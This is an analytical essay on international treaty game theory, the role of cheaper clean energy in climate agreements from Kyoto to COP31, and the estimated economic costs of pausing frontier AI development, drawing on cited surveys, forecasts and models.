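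A technology that eliminates only part of a country's emissions can also change how many countries join a treaty. Karp and Simon give an example in which countries choose between coal, gas and solar power. Switching from coal to solar avoids 1 unit of emissions and costs 3.5, and four countries join, as in the simple case. Engineers then develop a gas plant that avoids 0.6 units and costs 0.65. The gas plant is slightly too expensive for a country acting alone, but worthwhile for any group of two or more.

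Two treaties are now possible. Two countries could agree to use gas, with nobody else joining them, or eight countries could agree to use solar power. In the treaty of eight, each member gets 8 − 3.5 = 4.5. If one left, the other seven would find solar power too expensive and switch to gas, which would avoid only 4.2 units in total, so the leaver would get 4.2, less than the 4.5 it gets by staying.

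The same invention could therefore double the treaty's membership to eight, raising total welfare from 26 to 52, or halve it to two, lowering total welfare to 10.7. The larger treaty is also fragile. If the gas plant cost 0.75, seven members would be enough to make solar power worthwhile, but each of them would do better by leaving, so only the treaty of two would survive.

### Technologies that get cheaper as others adopt them

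Barrett's *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) considers treaties in which countries agree to develop and adopt a new technology. Hoel and de Zeeuw's *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2009) summarises Barrett's conclusion as generally negative, except for technologies with increasing returns, which become cheaper or more useful to each country as more countries adopt them. Barrett's *Getting to Zero* (2022) gives ships that run on ammonia as one example. A shipping company gains little from buying one until ports in many countries sell ammonia.

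Suppose that a switch costs a country 3 if it is the only one to make it, and 0.3 less for each other country that also switches. Each switch still gives every country a benefit of 1. No country will switch first. But if seven countries have switched, the next one pays only 0.9 and switches out of self-interest, as do the last two. With all ten on board, the cost is 0.3 and no country wants to go back. The treaty now has to get countries past the tipping point of seven, but it doesn't have to stop them from leaving afterwards.

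In this game, cheaper technology helps. If research reduced the starting cost from 3 to 2, the tipping point would fall from seven countries to four. Barrett argues that this is a reason to fund research even when the direct savings are small, because research may turn a game in which countries want to free-ride into one in which they want to match each other.

Switching early is risky, however. If a country switches and only two others follow, it pays 2.4 for a benefit of 1. Narita and Wagner, in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, point out that the feature that makes full cooperation stable also makes it harder for countries to predict what others will do. Solar power's learning curve also creates a kind of increasing return, but it rewards countries for waiting as well.

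In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, the cost of the technology depends on how much countries spend on research. For example, ten countries might be able to spend 10 in total to bring the cost of switching down to 2 per country, or 40 to bring it down to 1. If each contributes 4 towards the larger budget, all of them will switch without a treaty, and each will get 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. No country gains by withholding its share, because the budget would fall short and nobody would switch. But if no country contributes, none gains by contributing alone, so this outcome requires each government to expect the others to pay.

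If they do expect it, a large treaty can improve on the result. Nine members could pay for the smaller research budget and switch at a cost of 2, which would give each of them about 5.9. If one left, the remaining eight would get only 4.75 each by carrying on, so they would dissolve the treaty and return to the arrangement that gives everyone 5. The ninth country therefore stays. If bringing the cost down to 1 took a budget of more than 90, countries would have no such arrangement to return to, and the stable treaty would achieve very little.

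In *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, Heal and Kunreuther (2011) apply the idea of tipping to treaty membership. Joining gets cheaper as the treaty grows, because members share research costs and fewer of their competitors burn cheap fossil fuels. Staying out may get more expensive if members tax imports from outsiders. Their best historical example is unleaded petrol. The United States moved first, finding a new additive and working out how to modify engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to build such engines for the American market anyway, so the countries that followed mostly paid only to convert their refineries.

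They also give an example with ten unequal players. A player who joins gets 1 for every other player who joins, and a player who stays out gets 0.91 times its own number. If player ten joins, player one can get 1 instead of 0.91 and joins too. Player two then compares 2 with 1.82 and joins, and so on up to player nine. If player ten later leaves, the others also leave one by one. The example is flawed, however, because player ten gets 9 by joining and 9.1 by staying out even after all the others have joined. Somebody would therefore have to pay it to go first.

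### Two powers and a rising cost

The simple model can also describe a pause on frontier AI. Suppose two equally matched powers are deciding whether to pause. Each power's pause reduces the danger to both, which is worth 1 to each of them, and costs the power that pauses c. One power's payoffs are:

| | The other power pauses | The other power continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2 − c | 1 − c |
| Continue | 1 | 0 |

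If c is below 1, each power pauses whatever the other does. If c is between 1 and 2, each would rather continue development while the other pauses, but both prefer a joint pause to no pause. A treaty between them is stable because if one leaves, the other also resumes development. If c is above 2, even a joint pause leaves both worse off, so they won't agree to one.

If the cost of pausing starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.3 a year, both powers would pause without a treaty in the first year. For the next three years, at costs of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, they would pause only under a treaty, and their combined gain from it would fall from 1.8 to 0.6. In the fifth year the cost reaches 2 and they would gain nothing from a treaty. If inspections cost each power 0.4, the treaty would stop being worthwhile once the cost of pausing reached 1.6.

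A falling cost would move the two powers through the same stages in reverse, from no agreement to a treaty to voluntary restraint. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that delay helps with climate and hurts with AI. The result depends on there being only two powers, since a treaty between two can't get smaller. With ten AI powers, a rise in c from 1.5 to 6.5 would raise stable membership from two to seven, just as it does for emissions. The treaty would become impossible only when c passed 10.

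Signing early doesn't solve the problem by itself, because both powers would have a reason to leave a treaty signed at a cost of 1.4 if the cost later rose above 2. Growing fear of AI would offset some of the rise in cost. If governments came to value each pause at 2 instead of 1, the limits of 1 and 2 would double to 2 and 4.

The participation game also assumes that members keep their promises. At a cost of 1.5, a power that secretly breaks the pause gets 1 a year instead of 0.5 until the other finds out. Harstad notes that this can make compliance harder to secure than participation. Suppose both powers value next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, and each stops pausing for good once it catches the other cheating. If detection takes one year, neither gains by cheating as long as c is below 1.9. If it takes five years, the limit falls to about 1.6.

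### Unequal powers and the danger of falling behind

Real AI powers are not equal. Suppose a pause costs the leading power 2.3 and the other 1.2. A joint pause gives each of them a benefit of 2, so the leader loses 0.3 and refuses, even though the two together would gain 0.5. The other power gains 0.8, so it could persuade the leader to join with a payment or concession worth between 0.3 and 0.8, if they can find one that both trust.

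The simple model also leaves out the harm a country suffers when its rival gets ahead. In the table, pausing alone costs no more than pausing together. Suppose falling behind adds 0.5 to the cost. At c = 0.8, a power that pauses alone then gets −0.3, so neither will pause first. Each would still keep to a joint pause, which gives it 1.2, rather than break it for 1. Each only needs to be confident that the other will pause too, much like countries deciding whether to switch to a new fuel.

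That confidence isn't enough if the power that gets ahead also gains from its lead. If the lead is worth 0.5, breaking the pause brings 1.5 instead of 1.2, and each power is tempted to cheat even though c is below 1. Rivalry can therefore make a treaty necessary, and inspections important, while c is still low.

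## Did cheaper clean energy bring countries into climate agreements?

In theory, cheaper emissions cuts can lead more countries to join a climate treaty, lead fewer to join, or leave membership unchanged. The history of Kyoto and Paris gives some evidence of which happened. Cheaper technology could affect whether a government signs a treaty, whether it accepts a real limit, and whether its country cuts emissions, with or without a treaty.

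Signing climate agreements never depended much on cost. Most parties to the Kyoto Protocol had no emissions target, so they gave up nothing by joining, even though solar power was still expensive. Cheaper technology could matter only to governments that had to give something up, most importantly the United States.

### What the United States objected to

In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95–0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997). The resolution opposes any climate agreement that limits the emissions of industrialised countries unless it also sets specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries over the same period. It also opposes any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but it was a strong warning because ratifying a treaty takes the votes of two-thirds of senators.

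Cheaper clean energy would have helped with the condition on cost, but not directly with the condition on developing countries, although the two overlap. The senators expected economic harm, including trade disadvantages, partly because of the size of the cuts and partly because countries such as China, India and Mexico would be exempt. Suppose an American steelmaker emits two tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> for each tonne of steel, and a treaty makes it pay $50 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>. Its costs rise by $100 per tonne of steel, while an exempt competitor's costs don't rise. If better technology reduced the cost to $10 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, the disadvantage would shrink to $20. Giving the competitor the same limit could remove the disadvantage without any new technology.

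The Clinton administration signed Kyoto in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it. George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), he objected that Kyoto exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. He also refused to limit CO<sub>2</sub> from American power plants, citing energy shortages in California, the country's dependence on coal for more than half its electricity and the lack of commercial technology for capturing CO<sub>2</sub>. Cheap solar power and batteries would have weakened his case against limiting power-plant emissions, but not his objection about China and India.

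### From Copenhagen to Paris

Kyoto's first targets ran until 2012, and many people expected governments to agree on a successor in Copenhagen in December 2009. Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, describes how a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, worked out a political deal after two weeks of fruitless negotiations. Under the deal, called the Copenhagen Accord, each country would make a voluntary pledge. Japan and Russia later refused new targets under Kyoto, and Canada withdrew from it. In December 2015, 195 countries and the European Union adopted the Paris Agreement.

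The timing of the price falls fits the idea that technology made the difference. Much of the decline came after Copenhagen, and a good part of that came before Paris. The cost of building a solar plant fell by about 40% between 2012 and 2015.

In May 2015, Christiana Figueres, then head of the UN's climate secretariat, named technological advances as the first of several factors that had created "a very changed political environment" since the Copenhagen summit (McGuirk, 2015, *UN climate chief says technology has changed carbon politics*). Solar panels had become 80% cheaper, and solar power cost no more than grid electricity in at least 60 countries. Investors had put a record $271 billion into renewable energy in 2014.

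Figueres knew the negotiations well, and she was right that a deal was within reach. But she was also trying to persuade governments to accept one, and at least one of her figures looks too high. She said that the number of laws and regulations on climate and renewable energy had increased twentyfold since the Copenhagen conference. A survey cited by Falkner counted 426 climate laws and policies worldwide by the time of the conference and 804 by the end of 2014, which is not quite double. She may have been counting more kinds of regulation.

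Falkner also thinks cheaper technology was an important factor. Large emitters had grown more confident that a gradual move to low-carbon energy wouldn't harm their long-term growth. China's position had changed the most. At Copenhagen it offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output, which let total emissions rise as the economy grew. Before Paris, it signalled that it would commit to no further rise in total emissions after 2030.

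Other things had changed too. Air pollution had become a serious domestic problem for the Chinese government, giving it another reason to burn less coal. American utilities were switching from coal to cheap shale gas, which also made Barack Obama's pledge easier to offer. France prepared for its conference more inclusively than Denmark had for Copenhagen, and China and the United States announced their pledges together in November 2014. With only one successful conference and this many possible causes, it is very hard to say how much the price of solar panels contributed.

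### Paris asked for less

Countries may also have accepted Paris because it required less of them. Falkner argues that Kyoto's binding targets turned each negotiation into a fight over how to divide the burden. Paris let each country choose its own contribution, so large emitters that had blocked earlier deals were willing to support it. Falkner also credits skilled diplomacy, but doubts it would have been enough without voluntary pledges.

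The timing supports this explanation. Leaders had already turned to voluntary pledges at Copenhagen, when solar electricity cost about nine times what it does now. Falkner notes that Copenhagen was also the first time large developing countries showed they were willing to contribute without waiting for rich countries to meet their existing commitments. So perhaps the most important change in which countries were willing to make pledges came before most of the recent fall in costs.

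The Paris Agreement's design also helped the United States join. It requires every country to submit a plan, which partly meets the Senate's condition on developing countries. It lets each country decide whether joining requires a vote in parliament or only a decision by the government, partly because the United States had long asked for this. Obama joined by executive decision in 2016. The Senate never voted on the agreement, so there was no test of whether cheaper clean energy had changed senators' minds.

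Lower costs might have led to the looser design. In *The new mode of climate governance*, Patt (2020) argues that Kyoto's negotiators chose binding targets because they assumed that cutting emissions was expensive and that no country would pay for it unless others did too. As renewable energy became cheaper, countries had more reasons of their own to act. Patt compares this to the first wave of Covid-19, when governments imposed costly lockdowns without a treaty because each wanted to protect its own population. If countries cut emissions for their own reasons, a climate treaty could concentrate on sharing data and helping poorer countries.

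This may explain why governments have been content to keep the Paris design, but it explains the design's origin less convincingly. Leaders adopted voluntary pledges in 2009, when clean energy was still expensive, because they couldn't agree on binding targets.

### Three countries where cheaper renewables changed little

Lower costs could at least have led countries to promise more in each new round of climate plans under the Paris Agreement. *Decreasing costs of renewables* (Eckstein, Kurdziel and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico. For each country, one report covers how cheaper renewables could change the power sector, and another covers how officials set climate and energy targets.

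Argentina could have generated much more renewable electricity than it planned. Its existing targets would bring renewables to 20% of its electricity in 2025 and potentially 25% in 2030. The NewClimate Institute (2020), which worked on the study, calculated that lower costs made 28–30% possible in 2025 and 38–43% in 2030. Experts and others working on energy were somewhat aware that costs were falling, but this knowledge had not reached the main planning processes.

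In the press release *Falling costs for renewables do not automatically lead to increased climate protection*, Fraunhofer ISI, the German institute that coordinated the project, reports no sign that cheaper renewables were leading to more ambitious climate targets in any of the three countries. Energy policy was largely separate from climate policy and sometimes contradicted it. A government could therefore promise lower emissions in its Paris plan while continuing to promote fossil fuels at home.

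Eckstein and colleagues found several reasons why a global fall in prices had so little local effect. Developers of renewable projects often paid higher interest rates than developers of fossil-fuel projects. New solar and wind farms needed investment in the grid, so cheaper solar farms didn't always make the whole electricity system cheaper. Governments kept changing their rules and designed support schemes badly. All three countries had long-established fossil-fuel industries with a strong interest in keeping their place in the electricity system.

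Eckstein and colleagues studied only three countries, all with fossil-fuel industries, so their findings may not hold elsewhere. They also published before the end-of-2020 deadline for updated plans. Renewables have become cheaper since then, and they expected falling costs to shift the argument in favour of renewables. Their study is good evidence that lower costs don't automatically produce stronger pledges, but it can't rule out a slower effect.

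### New industries and old ones

A slower effect can arise through new businesses. If a government subsidises solar power, installers hire workers, factories open and farmers rent out their fields. People who earn money from solar power then have a reason to vote and lobby for more climate policy. Political scientists call this policy feedback. A government can use it deliberately by starting with subsidies and leaving carbon prices or coal closures until there are enough supporters to defend those measures, an approach called policy sequencing.

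Patt similarly argues that the economic and political forces for stronger climate policy are now greater inside individual countries than they ever were in UN negotiations. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Technology improvement and emissions reductions as mutually reinforcing efforts* (2015) argues that pledges lead countries to build more solar and wind farms, which lowers the cost of the technology and makes further emissions cuts easier to promise. If so, pledges and lower costs each contribute to the other, which makes it harder to tell how much of the growth in pledges the lower costs caused.

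The three-country study found that fossil-fuel companies also have workers and political allies. A clean-energy industry also doesn't always need strict limits at home. China's solar manufacturers benefit when other countries set climate targets, but they can sell plenty of panels even if China keeps its coal plants. China has the largest clean-energy industry but has not accepted an especially tight limit. In September 2025 it promised to cut its emissions by only 7–10% from their peak by 2035.

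### The United States left twice

The American government's willingness to accept climate limits has depended on which party held the presidency. If lower costs steadily made limits easier to accept, that willingness should have grown steadily instead. Clinton's administration signed Kyoto, and George W. Bush rejected it. Obama joined Paris, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted a few months. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), and the United States is due to leave the underlying 1992 climate convention in 2027.

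Solar power was much cheaper at each US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement than when Obama joined it. Lower costs weren't enough to keep the country in the agreement, though they may have made it easier for Democratic presidents to offer larger emissions cuts.

American companies kept building solar farms, but US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) attributed the rise to growing electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. Cheap solar power can reduce emissions in a country that rejects any limit on them, but without a limit they can still rise if electricity demand grows faster than clean supply.

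The agreement did not collapse after the United States withdrew. Other countries, led by China, continued to build renewables and make climate commitments (Sadasivam, 2025). Cheap energy could explain this, because a country that saves money by building solar farms has no reason to stop when another country leaves. The treaty's design could also explain it, since a government has little to gain by leaving an agreement that lets it choose its own target.

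### Pledges and emissions in 2026

Since the Paris Agreement, countries have installed solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UNEP text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Growth in global emissions has also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In 2025 emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes, roughly the same as in 2024.

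The latest pledges are still weak. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) describes a UN review of plans from 154 countries, which produce 71% of global emissions. The plans would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also met their conditional targets. A reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels. A year earlier, the UN estimated a 10% cut, but that estimate included the United States and relied on modelling for many plans that countries had not yet submitted. UNEP, which measures from 2025 instead, expects the new pledges to cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035.

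A country can also tighten its pledge without committing to any extra effort. Suppose it expects to emit 100 million tonnes in 2035 and promises to stay at that level. Solar power then becomes so cheap that the country's utilities switch to save money, and expected emissions fall to 80 million tonnes. The government can now lower its target by 20%, to 80 million tonnes, without agreeing to do anything that wouldn't have happened anyway.

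UNEP's annual warming projections roughly show how much the pledges add to existing policies. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), and those for 2026 from ABC News.

| UNEP report | Warming by 2100 if countries fulfil their pledges | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5–2.8°C | 3.1°C | 0.3–0.6°C |
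| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C | 0.3–0.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 0.2°C |

The difference is now small, so fulfilling the pledges as a whole would require little beyond what countries are already doing. This measure is imperfect because UNEP changed some of its methods and data over these years, the American withdrawal alone added about 0.1°C to the pledge figure, and some current policies exist because governments made earlier pledges. According to Falkner, UNEP's projection for the original Paris pledges was much worse, at 3.5°C. Pledges have therefore improved since 2015, but so has the path countries are on under current policies.

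The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, COP31, had similarly mixed results. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. But governments failed to agree on the conference's main political text. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. A small group of countries had blocked such language, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) puts most of the blame on the European Union, and reports that governments also failed to agree on guidance for future national pledges.

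Cheap clean technology helps more with a target for electricity use than with a commitment to give up fossil fuels. A country can meet the electricity target by building things that may save it money, but an oil exporter that agrees to phase out fossil fuels gives up income no matter how cheap solar panels become.

### How much of the claim survives

The second premise of the argument about delay was that cheaper abatement made it easier for countries to participate in climate agreements. The best evidence is about emissions rather than participation. Utilities and households now buy clean technology because it saves them money, which has probably helped slow the growth of global emissions, along with domestic climate policies. Treaty membership may have added little. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares the emissions of countries that accepted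 commitments with a weighted average of countries that did not, and finds no statistically detectable effect of either Kyoto or Paris. The method can detect treaty effects, since it finds one for a 2016 treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases.

That comparison could miss some of what the treaties achieved. If a treaty led Germany to buy more solar panels, panels would have become cheaper for both members and non-members, and emissions could have fallen in both groups. But even then, cheaper technology would have cut emissions without leading more countries to accept a limit.

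The evidence that lower costs made countries accept limits is weaker. Lower costs probably helped China and some other large emitters offer more at Paris than at Copenhagen. The switch to voluntary pledges probably mattered more, because leaders had already made it while solar power was expensive, and because it removed the dispute over who should cut how much. Since Paris, when clean energy has been cheapest, pledges have improved only modestly and the United States has left the agreement twice.

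Lower costs also have not led governments to return to binding international targets. Dozens of countries accepted such targets at Kyoto in 1997, when cutting emissions was much more expensive than it is now, although some of the targets required no cuts.

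## What would a pause on frontier AI cost today?

If a pause began now, the United States would probably lose less than 1% of GDP over the first two years, mostly because companies would build fewer data centres and shareholders would spend less. The larger cost would come later, from losing the growth that better models would have brought. Forecasts of that growth range from less than 1% of output in ten years to more than 50% in four years.

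A pause would eliminate some benefits and shift others from one group to another. If a cancer drug arrives two years late, patients lose and nobody gains. If an AI company never releases its next translation model, human translators keep some of the income that the company loses. If the American lead over China shrinks, China's position improves by as much as America's worsens. A government may care about all three, but only the late drug is clearly a net loss for the world.

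### Time saved and productivity so far

Scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. These figures are self-reported, and saved hours don't turn directly into discoveries. The scientists also reported a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of AI output to check.

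During a pause, scientists would still save those seven hours a week and would miss out only on the extra time newer models would save. If next year's models would save nine hours, each scientist would miss out on two hours a week.

*How scientists use Claude* (2026), by economists at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's model. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of the report, existing AI could take over 27–52% of the hours in a new research project if scientists used it fully, with a median of 38%. If working hours were the only constraint, a 38% saving would let scientists do about 1.6 times as much research. Automating the whole process could raise output sixteenfold. Scientists could still achieve the smaller gain during a pause, but they would need better models to approach the larger one. Both figures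 are probably too high, since laboratory work and clinical trials also take time.

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 98% of the scientists it surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. This figure reflects their hopes and doesn't distinguish between today's models and later ones.

AI's gains are still hard to find in the economy as a whole. Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who once chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI has begun to raise American productivity a little, but in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom,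 and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, which rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

One reason is that most firms use AI little or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues also found. Furman made the same point in July 2026, in remarks reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). He guessed that only about a tenth of firms had worked out how to get large gains, and said that even if models never improved again, people were using only a fraction of what the models could already do. He expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%. Some of that rise would happen during a pause, as other firms learned to use existing models.

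### What newer models might add

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ very widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them and adds a survey whose respondents included 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The lowest well-known forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The forecast in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) is among the highest.

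| Forecast | Effect on output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% more productivity over ten years | AI can profitably do few tasks, many of them low in value |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | GDP growth of 2.5% a year | AI improves a lot, but firms adopt it slowly |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 | AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030 |
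| Wachter and Wachter, low case | 5 points of extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI firms' productivity jumps once, by a factor of 2.7 |
| Wachter and Wachter, high case | 58 points of extra GDP growth by 2030 | Further jumps of the same size follow |

Acemoglu starts from the tasks people do at work and asks which of them AI can take over at a profit. Wachter and Wachter start from company spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and plan about $755 billion for 2026. If their managers expect at least to break even, they must expect AI to become far more productive. The spending is good evidence of what the managers believe, but if they are wrong, a forecast based on it would be wrong too.

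The forecasters also disagree about whether AI can do research, including research on AI. If it can, each improvement speeds up the next and growth could keep accelerating; otherwise, the gains are probably temporary. Bottlenecks can also limit the gains. A hospital with a program that reads scans instantly still needs surgeons, so its patients may wait nearly as long as before.

Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected economic growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%.

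None of these is a forecast of a pause, but the survey also asked about slow progress. In that scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, which is close to what the best models can do already. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* says the median economist expects 2% growth in that case, half a percentage point less than the same economists expect overall. If a pause lowered annual growth by half a point, the economy would be about 1% smaller after two years than it would have been without the pause, and about 9% smaller after twenty. The loss from a short pause would be smaller if growth caught up afterwards.

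The loss is larger if the pause prevents rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, calculates that the American economy would reach $54.7 trillion a year by 2050 if it grew 3.5% a year, $11 trillion more than if it grew 2.5%.

Figures like these also don't subtract any harm that AI causes. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that, without stronger climate policy, the extra warming from AI would cancel between a fifth and a quarter of its economic gains.

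### The price of slower progress

Matt Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, a 2026 essay, works out what a small change in the speed of progress is worth. Suppose American income per person grows by 2.1% in one year instead of the usual 2%, then goes back to 2%. Progress has been 5% faster for a year. Each American is $90 a year richer from then on, and the average American has about 25 working years left:

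$90 × 25 years × 340 million people = $765 billion

Clancy assumes that medical progress also speeds up by 5%, which adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each person's life. The lowest official American value for a year of life is $282,000:

0.005 × $282,000 × 340 million people ≈ $479 billion

The total is about $1.2 trillion. A fuller model, which includes discounting and people not yet born, gives the same answer.

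The essay is about the benefits of faster progress and doesn't discuss a pause on AI, but the same calculation can be used to estimate the cost of slower progress. If a pause made American progress 5% slower for one year, it would cost about $1.2 trillion. A 10% slowdown would cost about twice as much. Nobody knows which percentage to use, because nobody knows how much of next year's progress depends on models that don't exist yet.

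A more serious objection is that the calculation includes the cost of delay but leaves out risk. It treats everything that arrives sooner as good, while a pause is meant to delay something that might be very dangerous. The average American is about 40 and has around 40 years left, so at Clancy's value for a year of life, the remaining lives of 340 million Americans would be worth roughly $3,800 trillion. A delay that cost $1.2 trillion would be worth it if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.03 percentage points, or one in 3,200. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%.

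That doesn't prove a pause is worthwhile. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that a pause would do nothing to reduce it, should still count the whole $1.2 trillion as a loss. And the values economists derive from small risks to individuals may not apply to the death of a whole population.

### Data centres and chips

American companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Relative to the size of the economy, that would be more than the railways cost.

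Data-centre spending has raised GDP by much less than the amount spent. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. One reason is that most of the equipment is imported. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP, so GDP doesn't change. The boom also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing.

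Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported an older calculation by Furman that American growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman subtracted that spending and kept everything else the same, including the imports and interest rates that went with the boom. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI investment contributed less to growth than to demand once they took imports into account. The 0.3% is a better guide than Furman's older figure to what the country would lose.

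Money that companies have not yet spent would not be lost in a pause. If a pause led Microsoft to cancel a $10 billion data centre, the builders and chip makers would lose the work, but Microsoft could use the $10 billion for something else. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had driven up the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to raise overall inflation, so some buyers would gain from a pause.

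Existing data centres would lose some of their value, though most could keep running current models. Suppose the price of renting a chip falls from $3 an hour to $2. The owner loses a dollar an hour, but a hospital that was already renting the chip saves a dollar an hour. The world loses only to the extent that chips stand idle or do less useful work than they would have done without a pause. The lost income could still ruin the owners. Wachter and Wachter think the five big firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending, and a pause would make that growth less likely.

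### Share prices and savings

Adding up the services lost in a pause, the lower value of data centres and the fall in share prices would count much of the same loss three times. A data centre is worth what its owner expects to earn from it, and that value is reflected in the owner's share price. If a pause cut the expected earnings by $1 billion, the data centre and the owner's shares would each lose about $1 billion in value.

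A fall in share prices would also reduce spending, because people spend less when their savings shrink. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says that hopes for AI have raised share prices and that households have spent some of the gain. Many of the people a fall would affect never chose to bet on AI. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, so anyone with a pension in an index fund has a good deal of money in them.

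Furman estimates that the data-centre boom and the rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6%. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would not be a recession. Furman warns that this result comes from only one model. A pause might do less damage than this, because companies would still need data centres to run existing models, but it might do more if it caused a panic.

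Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by an investor worried about his own portfolio, looks directly at a pause. It would be an international one, lasting for two years from the start of 2028 and slowing AI progress by a factor of five. These are the median estimates of the change in share values:

| Companies | Immediately | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | −69% | −64% |
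| Chip makers | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12% | −1% |
| All of the above | −28% | −18% |

Shares lose about $20 trillion at once and win back about $7 trillion of it within a year.

The length of the pause makes little difference in this model. Shares fall by 27.5% if it lasts one year and 29.6% if it lasts four. Part of the fall comes from a brief panic, and part from the assumption that governments would keep restricting AI afterwards, so that it improved only half as fast as it would without regulation. The fall also depends on where AI's near-term value comes from, ranging from 22% if most of it comes from existing models to 31% if most comes from models not yet trained.

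The boldest assumption is that, without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040. This is the investor's guess at what markets will believe in 2028. That rate is twelve times what the economists in the survey expect, and shareholders who expected less growth would lose less from a pause. One reader also objected that *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* treats the stock market as the economy. Investors who sell AI shares usually invest the money elsewhere, which can help other businesses grow faster.

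AI shares can also fall a long way without a pause. 冯 reported that seven of the biggest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in value on 23 July 2026, during a worldwide sell-off of AI shares. If chip makers' shares fell by a quarter before a pause began, that would be nearly half the fall the investor expects for them in a pause. Their shareholders would then have less left to lose, but chip makers with weaker finances might find a second fall harder to survive.

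### Position relative to rivals

Losing rank is the only cost of a pause that depends almost entirely on who else pauses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

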